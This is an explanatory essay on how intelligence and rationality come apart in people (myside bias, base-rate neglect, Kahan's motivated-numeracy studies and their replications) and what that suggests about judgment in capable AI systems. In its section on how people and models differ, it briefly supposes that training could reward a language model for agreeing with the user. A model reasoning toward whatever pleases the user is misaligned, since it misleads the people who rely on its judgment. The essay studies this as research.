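# Human intelligence and rationality come apart: what this shows about judgment in capable AI

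## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence and rationality are different qualities, and a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Intelligence is what IQ tests measure. Rationality is believing what the evidence supports and acting in ways that serve one's aims. In the early 1990s the psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for irrational thinking in people of adequate intelligence, and psychologists have since measured how closely the two qualities are correlated. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now start from the observation that intelligent people can be irrational when they ask how very capable AI systems will think. They mainly mean language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

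Set out as premises, the inference is short:

1. In people, intelligence and good judgment come apart.
2. AI systems are growing more capable.
3. Capability alone is therefore no reason to expect good judgment from AI systems.

Psychologists have good evidence for the first premise, though the correlations between intelligence and rational thinking range from about zero to moderate, depending on the skill. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, called intelligence "no inoculation against many of the sources of irrational thought". A dissociation is a weak or absent correlation between abilities that one might expect to go together.

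Few people dispute the second premise, but it has a gap that matters for judgment. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around 2024. It adds that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify, and much of what people call judgment consists of such tasks.

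### The weak conclusion and the strong one

People can solve hard problems and still judge badly, so skill at hard problems does not guarantee good judgment. This conclusion is weak, because it would hold even if every capable AI system judged superbly. But it does mean that anyone who plans to rely on a system's judgment has to test that judgment directly.

The stronger prediction that capable AI systems will reason in motivated or unwise ways does not follow from the fact that intelligence doesn't guarantee rationality in people. Height doesn't guarantee skill at chess either, but that is no reason to expect tall people to play badly. Supporting the prediction would require an explanation of what causes these faults in people, and evidence that the same cause, or a similar one, operates in AI systems.

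In a blog post, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) wrote that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their behaviour is "a hot mess". Most work on the danger of AI pursuing the wrong goal nevertheless assumes that smart AI will pursue its goals consistently. He went on to compare intelligence with consistency of behaviour across animals, people, organisations and machines.

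### Intelligence, rationality and judgment

Intelligence, or cognitive ability, is the ability to solve problems when told to do one's best, as when a child quickly finds the next figure in a row of patterns. Capability is how well an AI system performs difficult tasks, such as finding the fault in a long computer program. It is the nearest counterpart to intelligence, but the two are different measures, even when a model takes an IQ test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models already score above the human average on such tests. They argue that the puzzle-solving these tests measure goes along with some wider ability at best "in one species", and that nobody can assume it does in a machine.

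Rationality has two parts. Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that fit the evidence, as when a driver sees her fuel gauge on empty and believes the tank is nearly empty. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals, as when she stops at the next filling station because she wants to get home. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) applies both terms to a language model that helps doctors. The model needs epistemic rationality to interpret the clinical data correctly, and instrumental rationality to recommend the safest and most effective treatment.

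Definitions differ on whether rationality extends to the goals themselves. *Rationality versus Intelligence*, in Project Syndicate, includes "adopting appropriate goals" in its definition, while Stanovich and West use a narrower one that takes the goals as given. Under the narrower definition, an AI system that efficiently pursues a terrible goal is instrumentally rational, and the fault is in its goal. The narrower definition is better here because it distinguishes bad reasoning from bad aims.

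A well-known puzzle shows how someone can have an ability and fail to use it. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. Stanovich and West recount that the psychologist Shane Frederick found large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard making this mistake. They could all do the arithmetic but did not stop to check. In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich points out that IQ items often contain no such tempting wrong answer and that their instructions try to remove ambiguity, whereas the problems psychologists use to study irrationality leave more of the interpretation to the person.

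Judgment is rationality exercised where nobody says what the task is testing and no answer key exists. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) describe a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more of the patient's history. Nobody prompts her to consider doing so. Johnson and colleagues argue that calculation is difficult in situations that call for judgment because the values at stake may not fit on one scale, the possible outcomes may be too open to list, or the world may change faster than anyone can learn its pattern. They think AI has become smart without becoming correspondingly wise, and they attribute the shortfall to weak metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking.

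Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, focus heavily on abilities that models have already mastered and leave metacognition and social reasoning largely unmeasured. A rising benchmark score may therefore be excellent evidence of capability but little evidence of whether a model's judgment is good or bad.

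### Bias and motivated reasoning

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of correct belief or choice. Errors that fall sometimes on one side of the standard and sometimes on the other are a sign of unreliability, which may be just as harmful but has different causes.

Stanovich and West give an example in which the standard is Bayes' rule, the probability rule for revising a belief given new evidence. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it detects every infection, but also comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. If someone picked at random tests positive, the chance that he has the virus is about 2 per cent. Among 1,000 people, one has the virus, and the test also flags about 50 of the other 999 (0.05 × 999 ≈ 50), so about one positive result in 51 is genuine. The most common answer is 95 per cent, and people who give it err in the same direction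 because they ignore how rare the virus is.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered toward a conclusion that the reasoner wants for some reason other than its truth. The patient example doesn't involve it, because nobody there wants the patient to be ill. But suppose the driver with the empty tank is late for a meeting. She recalls that the gauge has been wrong before, decides that it probably reads low, and drives on. Each step may sound sensible, but she would have been far less ready to doubt the gauge if she had wanted an excuse to stop.

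Applying the term "motivated reasoning" to a language model raises the question of whether a model wants anything. Researchers can test for the pattern without answering that question. They can present the same evidence twice, change only which side it favours or which side the model has been told to take, and check whether the model rates its quality differently. If it does, its reasoning fits the pattern, whatever the cause.

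### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths. Developers first train it on an enormous body of mostly human text, a stage called pretraining. As Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and has to predict that word. An algorithm then adjusts the connections to make the next prediction better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the next stage, post-training, into several techniques. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward answers that people rate highly, and reward correct answers on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, a text in which the model works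 through the problem before it answers.

The same publication shows how a chain of thought can change a model's answer, using an example adapted from real responses to a riddle. The riddle describes something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube", then justified that answer line by line, though sugar cubes are white. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and chose the coffee bean.

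The training stages also reward different things. Predicting human text rewards a model for reproducing whatever people write, including bad arguments. Human ratings reward what raters like, which may not be true. Only the automatic checks reward correctness itself. A forum post, *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, comes close to the strong conclusion on these grounds. It argues that nothing in pretraining directly promotes rationality, so a model is rational only by imitation and may at some point start imitating something other than rational text. This is a serious argument about pretraining, but it is much weaker for models that have since had long training against checkable answers. It also leaves open how far the habits learned in that later training carry over to questions that no computer can check.

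### A correlation among people and a trend among models

The human finding is a weak correlation across individuals of one species. The original inference applies it to two different kinds of question about AI, and it does not settle either. The first is about a trend, whether judgment improves from each model to the next. The second is about a level, how good the judgment of a very capable model will be.

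A correlation records whether people who score above average on one test also tend to score above average on another. It doesn't measure the level of the scores, so adding ten points to everyone's score on the second test leaves it unchanged. A population with excellent judgment and one with terrible judgment can therefore show the same weak correlation with intelligence. AI systems may also fall well outside the range measured in people. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), describes human cognitive abilities as "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", and a correlation estimated among university students is a poor guide to abilities far beyond theirs.

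A trend across individuals need not hold when one individual changes. For example, faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they are more practised, but any one typist who speeds up makes more. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued formally that conclusions drawn from variation between people generally do not transfer to processes within a person. As evidence, *DTVEM-RE* (2026), a paper on statistical methods for clinical psychology, cites a study of 40 outpatients with anxiety or depression, whose individual patterns of symptoms differed substantially from the group's pattern. Using differences between people to predict how a series of machines will change is at least as unsafe as using them to predict how one person will change.

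The correlation could instead be computed across models, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did for capability, treating 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 like people taking a battery of tests. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, one common factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reported 66 per cent, compared with 40 to 50 per cent for human intelligence. If abilities are more strongly correlated in models than in people, one might hope that judgment improves along with the other abilities.

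Krakauer's own cautions count against that reading. Human test-takers are a sample from a natural population, while models are an engineered series, each meant to improve on the last. Later models do better than early ones at everything, which by itself makes all the scores rise together. The models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers tune them to known benchmarks. When Krakauer looked within separate periods, using four benchmarks, the common factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 on, though the later group has only four models. The core benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, so even a perfect correlation among them would show nothing about judgment.

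Pooling models from different years can also mislead. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, illustrates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data differs from the trend within each subgroup. For example, two models from one year might score 40 and 50 on capability and give 60 and 62 biased answers per hundred, while two from a later year score 80 and 90 and give 20 and 22. Across all four, the more capable models are much less biased, even though the more capable model within each year is slightly more biased. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models did better on questionnaires designed to measure rationality. Unlike the human correlation, this is evidence about models, but one would want to know how else the larger models differed from the smaller ones before attributing the result to size.

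### Where people and models may differ

We can still use the human finding to form hypotheses about language models. If the gap in people has causes, we can ask which of them a model shares. Three proposed differences between people and models are relevant to the answer.

People learn to reason partly from other people, but a language model learns almost entirely from human writing at first, and much of that writing argues for a position. The model could therefore learn one-sided argument along with logic. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a direct test. On a certain problem, people apply Bayes' rule well, yet they judge another person who reasons the same way to be incompetent and immoral, apparently because the correct answer violates a norm of appearing egalitarian. The researchers gave both tasks to two leading models and found the same inconsistency.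 This behaviour may come from human text or from post-training, since raters may well prefer the tactful answer.

People also have identity stakes in their beliefs, which models lack. A person who concludes that her political party is wrong about a tax may lose friends over it, so she has a reason to find fault with the evidence. If such stakes cause motivated reasoning in people, models should show less of it, unless training has supplied a substitute, such as a reward for agreeing with the user.

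The remaining difference is that developers can make a model reflect, by having it work through every problem at length. Thinking again is tiring for people, and Stanovich holds that it takes particular effort to set aside one's own view of the world and reason hypothetically. Johnson and colleagues suggest that many human biases may be side-effects of saving scarce mental resources, so a machine with computing power to spare might avoid them. They also note that computing power costs money, and that rules of thumb work for machines for the same reasons that they work for people. Longer reasoning helps only if it can change the answer, and the model that chose the sugar cube gave its line-by-line reasons after it had answered.

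## How far intelligence and rationality come apart in people

The share of very intelligent people who reason badly depends on how strongly intelligence and rationality correlate. A correlation, written r, is 0 when there is no link and 1 when the link is perfect. If intelligence and rationality follow the usual bell curves, people with an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above average, have a mean rationality 2r standard deviations above the population mean, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) within the group.

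If r is 0.3, the group's average is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.95. The population average is then 0.63 of the group's standard deviations below the group's average, so about 26 per cent of the group fall below the population average. If r is 0.7, the distance between the two averages is 1.96 of the group's standard deviations, and only about 2.5 per cent of the group fall below the population average.

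| Correlation between ability and rationality | People with an IQ of 130 who are below average in rationality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.17 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.54 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 2.5% |

Psychologists have published estimates across this whole range. Much of the disagreement comes from which biases they tested, and how.

### Biases that ability does not seem to reduce

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies that found no correlation between cognitive ability and a long list of classic biases. These include the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses, and anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimate toward it. The list also includes the sunk-cost effect (carrying on with a failing project because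 one has already paid for it), outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and base-rate neglect, the error that leads people to answer 95 per cent in the virus-test problem.

Myside bias, the tendency to evaluate or produce evidence in a way that favours one's own opinion, is also on the list, and the evidence for it is the most varied. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) trace the finding to the psychologist David Perkins, who asked people in the 1980s to write down arguments on a disputed issue. More intelligent people wrote more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less related to how many they wrote against their own position.

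Paul Klaczynski and colleagues later gave people descriptions of flawed experiments, some supporting their opinions and some contradicting them. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds of experiment. But people tended to be harsher when the results contradicted their opinions, and the size of that difference did not correlate with verbal ability.

Stanovich and West also found that bias in people's beliefs about society was independent of intelligence. Among the students they studied, smokers were less ready than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. The researchers compared the size of 15 such differences in more able and less able students, and none was smaller in the more able group. These differences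 do not show which side is wrong, though, and some may arise partly because the groups, such as smokers and non-smokers, have read different things.

The dangerous-car experiment avoids that problem by giving everyone the same facts. One group of participants read that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering a ban. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and that Germany was considering a ban. The statistic was true of the Ford Explorer. In the first group, 78.4 per cent favoured the ban, compared with 51.4 per cent in the second. When asked whether the car should be allowed on the streets like other cars, 73.7 per cent of the first group and 39.2 per cent of the second said no. Participants above the median in intelligence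 showed the bias just as much as those below it.

### Tasks where ability helps

In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at avoiding certain errors, such as probability matching. If a light turns red at random 70 per cent of the time, the best policy is to guess red every time, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess red on about 70 per cent of turns, and are right only about 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

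Another is belief bias, in which people judge an argument's logic by whether they believe its conclusion. A typical problem asks whether a conclusion follows from two premises:

- All things that are smoked are good for the health.
- Cigarettes are smoked.
- Therefore, cigarettes are good for the health.

The conclusion is false, but it does follow from the premises. The instructions for this problem tell people that it is very important to assume the premises are true, even if they seem false. By contrast, when participants graded other students' reasoning about abortion, the instructions asked them only to rate its quality. They favoured their own side, and the more able participants did so as much as the rest. Stanovich, West and Toplak conclude that ability predicts performance when something in the task signals that people should set their beliefs aside, but few situations outside a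 courtroom come with that instruction.

Ability also helps somewhat with problems in probability and scientific reasoning. Stanovich and West's 2014 article puts the correlations between ability and performance on these problems at about 0.20 to 0.35. By the calculation above, roughly a quarter to a third of people with an IQ of 130 would still be below average at them.

### The bias blind spot

People tend to think that biases affect others more than themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich asked participants to read short descriptions of biases and rate how prone they and the average person were to each. Those who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and reflectiveness had larger blind spots.

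The New Yorker reported the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". One commenter in *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that the study itself describes most biases as less common among more able people. The study found that more able people were more inclined to think they were exempt from bias.

Abler people who think they are less biased than others may be right. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested this possibility with 653 adults in Canada and the United States, and then with another 404. They gave participants an ability test, whereas earlier studies had relied on self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The blind spot correlated with ability at 0.20 in both experiments. The second experiment also measured six of the biases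 directly. A larger blind spot went with less actual bias in only one of them, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait affects the judgment of others. Better reasoning therefore does not explain why the abler participants thought they were less biased.

Their answers may still not amount to self-deception. People read in the questionnaire that a bias is common before they rate how prone the average respondent is, so a high rating only agrees with what they have just read. They can accept that description without rating themselves high. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the others they tested. A correlation of 0.20 is also small, since it means the two measures share only 4 per cent of their variation (0.20²). The evidence that intelligent people are worse than others at recognising their own biases is weak, but these studies give no sign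 that they are better at it.

### Narrow samples and noisy scores

Most of the studies that found no correlation used university students, whom admissions offices select partly for ability. This selection narrows the range of ability, which lowers any correlation with it. If r is 0.5 in the whole population, and the standard deviation of students' ability scores is 60 per cent of the population's, r among students would be about 0.33. This follows from the standard formula ur/√(1 − r² + u²r²), where u is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 0.6.

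Stanovich, West and Toplak accept this caveat but reply that several of their correlations were "literally zero", and that a restricted range cannot shrink a substantial correlation to nothing. This is a fair reply if the true correlation is 0.5, but a weaker one if it is 0.15, because a correlation that small, reduced further among students, is easy to mistake for zero.

Noise in the scores has a similar effect. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects stable differences between people rather than chance. Dividing the observed correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable. Suppose an ability test with a reliability of 0.9 correlates at 0.30 with a bias score whose reliability is 0.4. The corrected correlation is 0.30/√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.50.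 With this correction, the share of people with an IQ of 130 who are below average in rationality falls from 26 to 12 per cent.

Bias scores are often this noisy. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, wrote two differently worded versions of a questionnaire with one problem for each of 13 biases. They gave one version to each of 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, and the biases grouped together differently in the two versions. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reports that the total scores had reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.23, and attributes the low reliability partly to using a single item for each bias.

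Some scoring rules add to the noise. Aczel and colleagues discuss a problem about a woman who has won three times in a row on a slot machine that pays out one time in ten. Researchers have used it to measure the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of luck makes the opposite result more likely. But they scored all wrong answers the same, including the answer that her chances had gone up, which is the opposite mistake.

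This objection applies less to the dangerous-car experiment than to the questionnaires. Each participant saw one version and received no individual bias score, so the experiment compares the average answers of large groups, in which chance variation mostly cancels out. The objection about student samples still applies.

### Estimates from large sets of tests

Researchers can also deal with noise by giving people many tests and estimating what the tests have in common, which statisticians call a latent variable. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality to 331 people aged 18 to 35 in Atlanta, about half of whom had never attended college. The latent variables for intelligence and rationality correlated at 0.54. A model that treated them as a single quality fitted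 the data significantly worse.

This link is much closer than the near-zero results suggest, and it comes from a broader sample, but the rationality measured is fairly narrow. The latent variable accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in scores on the conjunction fallacy task and 11 per cent on another, so Burgoyne and colleagues describe it as mainly probabilistic reasoning. They left out their fourth task because people who did well on everything else did worse on it. None of the four tasks measured myside bias.

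Total scores on longer tests of rationality correlate with ability about as strongly or more strongly. In 2016 Stanovich, West and Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has 20 subtests. Its total score correlated at 0.695 with a short ability test of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. In a *Book Review* (2017) of the volume that introduced the test, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie found this hard to reconcile with the claim that rationality and intelligence tests measure very different things. He expected the correlation to be even higher with a fuller IQ test.

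Ritchie's objection is strong against the claim that rationality as a whole is nearly independent of intelligence. But part of the overlap between the two comes from what the test's designers count as rationality. They include knowledge of probability, practical numeracy and financial literacy, and people who learn quickly probably know more about all three.

A study by Predrag Teovanović, Goran Knežević and Lazar Stankov suggests the opposite. They measured seven biases with many questions each, and Berthet reports that all but one of the scores had reliabilities above 0.70. Stankov reports in *Overemphasized "g"* (2017) that the biases correlate with one another at 0.06 on average, and that the two factors underlying them correlate with ability at about 0.17 on average. Correcting for noise, assuming reliabilities of 0.75, would raise the first figure only to 0.08. Stankov concludes that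 a broad quality of rationality may not exist, which would be a problem for both the claim that intelligence tests miss it and the claim that they capture it.

The high and low figures are more compatible than they look. Suppose each of 20 tests correlates with ability at only 0.17, and the tests correlate with one another at 0.06. The sum of all 20 scores would correlate with ability at about 0.52 (20 × 0.17, divided by √(20 + 380 × 0.06)). The small influence of ability on each test accumulates in the sum, while the peculiarities of each test largely cancel out. IQ can therefore predict a person's total score well even if it poorly predicts whether they will fall for any particular bias.

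The twin study that Dolan (2025) describes in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* links the two traits most closely, suggesting that irrationality may be just another measure of lower intelligence. Shared genes would help explain why the traits are correlated, but would not by themselves make the correlation large, since many other factors can affect the two traits differently.

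### The gap, bias by bias

Ability helps most clearly on problems that are openly about logic or probability. Burgoyne and colleagues' data include the correlation between each rationality task and Raven's matrices, a standard test of completing visual patterns. Correcting this correlation raises it from 0.33 to 0.54 for base-rate problems in which a stereotype conflicts with the numbers, and from 0.39 to 0.52 for the conjunction fallacy. Stanovich and West also found less belief bias in abler people, as did Mandel and colleagues.

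Performance on the four-card selection task is more weakly linked to intelligence. People see cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, and must choose which two to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many choose A and 4. The correlation with Raven's matrices was 0.19, or 0.26 after correction. However, the average score was below one in ten, and because nearly everyone failed, the task could not distinguish well between people.

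For the conjunction fallacy, the size of the gap between intelligence and rationality depends on how researchers present the problem. A well-known version describes Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ability made a difference when Burgoyne and colleagues showed people both statements together, but not when Mandel and colleagues had separate groups judge one statement each. The studies differ in other ways, but their results fit the idea that ability helps mainly when people can see the relevant comparison.

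Even for base-rate neglect alone, the correlation with intelligence varies between tasks. The task that Burgoyne and colleagues dropped was a base-rate problem about medical tests, much like the virus example. People with higher scores on Raven's matrices tended to give answers further from the correct one (r = 0.32 in the wrong direction). Stanovich and West found the same reversal in 1998.

Studies conflict on whether anchoring and outcome bias are related to cognitive ability. Stanovich and West found in 2008 that neither was, while Mandel and colleagues found that both shrank as ability rose, though the result for anchoring was only just significant. Mandel and colleagues count their outcome bias result as a replication, but the 2008 paper lists outcome bias among the biases unrelated to ability.

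Measures of framing and sunk-cost errors vary too much in reliability to support a single figure for their correlation with intelligence. In *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) reviewed 108 studies and found reliabilities from 0.17 to 0.85 for framing and from 0.03 to 0.76 for sunk costs. With a reliability of 0.17, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.2, even with a very reliable intelligence test. Low correlations from the less reliable tasks are therefore weak evidence about whether intelligent people avoid these errors.

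The evidence for near-independence from intelligence is strongest for myside bias. Studies have found it when people wrote arguments, graded them, criticised experiments or made a decision about a dangerous car. But Berthet and de Gardelle found that researchers had measured individual differences in this bias only with single-item tasks, and most participants were students, so there may still be a weak correlation in the wider population. If the correlation is zero, half of people with an IQ of 130 are more one-sided than the average person.

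## Experiments on identity and political reasoning in people

In studies of myside bias, intelligent people were about as one-sided as everyone else. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that on politically divisive questions, people who reason well are more one-sided than others, because they use their skill to defend their own group's view. If that were true of reasoning in general, an AI system could become a worse judge as it became more capable. Kahan's claim rests largely on one experiment, which other researchers have since repeated many times.

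### Why a false belief can pay

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues say they think people fit their reading of the evidence to the position that prevails in the groups they depend on. They call this identity-protective cognition. They reason that one citizen's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on policy, so getting the facts wrong doesn't make her more likely to become a victim of crime. But if she adopts a view that her friends and colleagues associate with the other side, she may lose their trust, and even work.

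On this account, the woman's belief is epistemically irrational, but holding it may be instrumentally rational. If everyone reasons this way, it harms the public as a whole because the country is slow to agree on which policies work, and no single voter can change that by being more accurate.

Few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, for example. Kahan and colleagues expect people with greater reasoning ability to use it to get closer to the truth on such questions.

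People can know what their friends think about guns without understanding statistics. Kahan thinks ability matters when the evidence is hard to read, because a skilled reader can find support in it that others would miss. He and his colleagues therefore predicted that political disagreement over such evidence would be greatest among the most skilled readers. The more common view is that people disagree about the facts because many of them do not understand the science, which implies that skilled readers should disagree less.

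### A table that is easy to misread

Participants in the experiment read about a fictional study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. Researchers had supposedly compared cities with and without the ban, and counted how many saw crime rise or fall over the next year. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers from one version:

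| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with the ban and in 107 of the 128 without it, so the cities with the ban did better. But two shortcuts lead to the opposite conclusion. A reader who looks only at the top row sees that crime rose in 223 cities and fell in 75, and blames the ban. Another looks only at the first column, compares 223 with 107, and overlooks that more than twice as many cities had the ban. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would fail.

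They gave the problem to 1,111 American adults in 2013. Some participants saw the table above, and others saw it with the column headings swapped, so that the ban was associated with more crime. The rest saw the same numbers presented as a trial of a skin cream, a topic with no political meaning. Everyone also took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a readiness to use it.

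Overall, 59 per cent chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. Among people who got at least seven of the numeracy questions right, 75 per cent read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57 per cent read the gun table correctly.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare liberal Democrats with conservative Republicans who saw the same gun table. At a numeracy score of three, people whose side the data favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than people on the other side. At a score of seven, the gap was 45 points. The skin-cream table produced no meaningful gap between the parties at either score.

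Their explanation is that people check their first impression only when they dislike it. A liberal who takes a shortcut when reading the table above gets the unwelcome answer that the ban raised crime. If she is good with numbers, she then works out the percentages and finds that the ban did better. A conservative who takes the same shortcut gets a welcome answer and stops there, however good he is with numbers.

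The estimates fit this explanation. When the correct answer suited their politics, highly numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate liberals, and the gap among conservatives was 21 points. When the correct answer conflicted with their politics, the gap was only 11 points for liberals and 3 for conservatives.

Even in these results, greater numeracy did not make people less accurate. Numerate people on opposing sides were further apart than less numerate people because they got more right answers when the data favoured their side, but did about as badly as everyone else when it did not. They failed to use their ability on unwelcome data, which is a milder fault than using it to reach false conclusions.

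The estimates are also imprecise. The 20-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 4. Only about a tenth of the sample, roughly 110 people, scored seven or more on the numeracy test. Dividing them among four versions of the table and two political sides leaves about 14 in each group.

### Repeating the experiment

The first attempts to repeat the result mostly succeeded. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four. One, by Kahan and Ellen Peters, had 1,596 participants. Another, by Nurse and Grant, gave 504 Australians data about climate change instead of guns.

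Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, mostly British, with a table of data on how a strict immigration policy affected radicalisation. Participants again interpreted the data in line with their political outlook, but the more numerate participants were no more polarised than the others. The sample was less than half the planned size, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

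Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017) had also reported a general bias that did not grow with numeracy. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project site, questioned whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a replication. Kahan and Peters argued more generally that the failed replications might come from small samples of easily recruited people who were not typical of the American public.

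Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel drawn at random from the national population, and one of the original researchers confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They registered their analysis in advance. Each participant saw the numbers from the original study in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

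People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate people also answered correctly more often, and numeracy helped almost equally whether the correct answer suited their politics (coefficient 0.111) or not (0.110). The interaction, which measures how much the bias grows with numeracy, was 0.002 (P = 0.94). If numeracy had no effect on the bias, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 94 per cent of the time.

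The bias was also much smaller than the 25 to 45 points in the original experiment. This may be partly because the original figures are for people well to the left or right of average, who probably hold stronger views than a typical participant.

On gun control, the topic Kahan used, the pattern was the opposite of his. People below the median in numeracy were 19.2 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, while people above it were only 1.9 points more accurate. This difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.089). On taxation, the pattern resembled Kahan's but was not significant either (P = 0.069). With five topics tested, two results that fell just short of significance in opposite directions look more like chance than a real difference between guns and taxes.

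Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results before their own study. They leave out two studies that Connor and colleagues list as successes, by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood, so the record is less lopsided than it seems. Still, the study by Stagnaro and colleagues is the largest of those whose size is known and the one designed to answer the objection about samples.

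Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about numeracy in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, which reports two experiments with 974 and 1,004 people in Britain. Participants read a table showing whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They favoured the answer that suited their ideology, and the bias was no larger among the numerate. The numerate did lose more accuracy when the topic changed from skin cream to prayer rooms, falling from 88.5 to 68.3 per cent in the first experiment. But they were still much more accurate on the prayer-room table than the least numerate, who scored 47 per cent.

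The second experiment also shows how much the bias depends on the difficulty of the problem. Participants who scored high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism were right 64.1 per cent of the time when the data showed extremism rising, and 31.1 per cent when it showed extremism falling. The researchers then showed everyone the same table with the percentages filled in. The high scorers were now right 64.1 and 62.2 per cent of the time, so the gap had almost vanished.

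No comparison group saw the table twice without the percentages, so practice may have contributed. In the first experiment, the researchers had tried explaining how to do the calculation, but this reduced the bias only slightly. Apparently many people will accept an unwelcome answer when they are shown it, but will not work it out themselves.

Studies of news headlines have had similar results. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* describes work by Batailler and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to judge a headline true if it matched their politics. Analytical thinkers did not show this bias more strongly than other people.

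### Loyalty or prior belief

A liberal who misreads a table showing that a gun ban raised crime may be protecting her standing among her friends, or she may find the arithmetic difficult and fall back on her existing belief that bans work. Swapping the column headings does not separate these explanations, because it changes both whether the answer suits her party and whether it fits her beliefs. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* criticises the standard experiments for confounding causes in this way.

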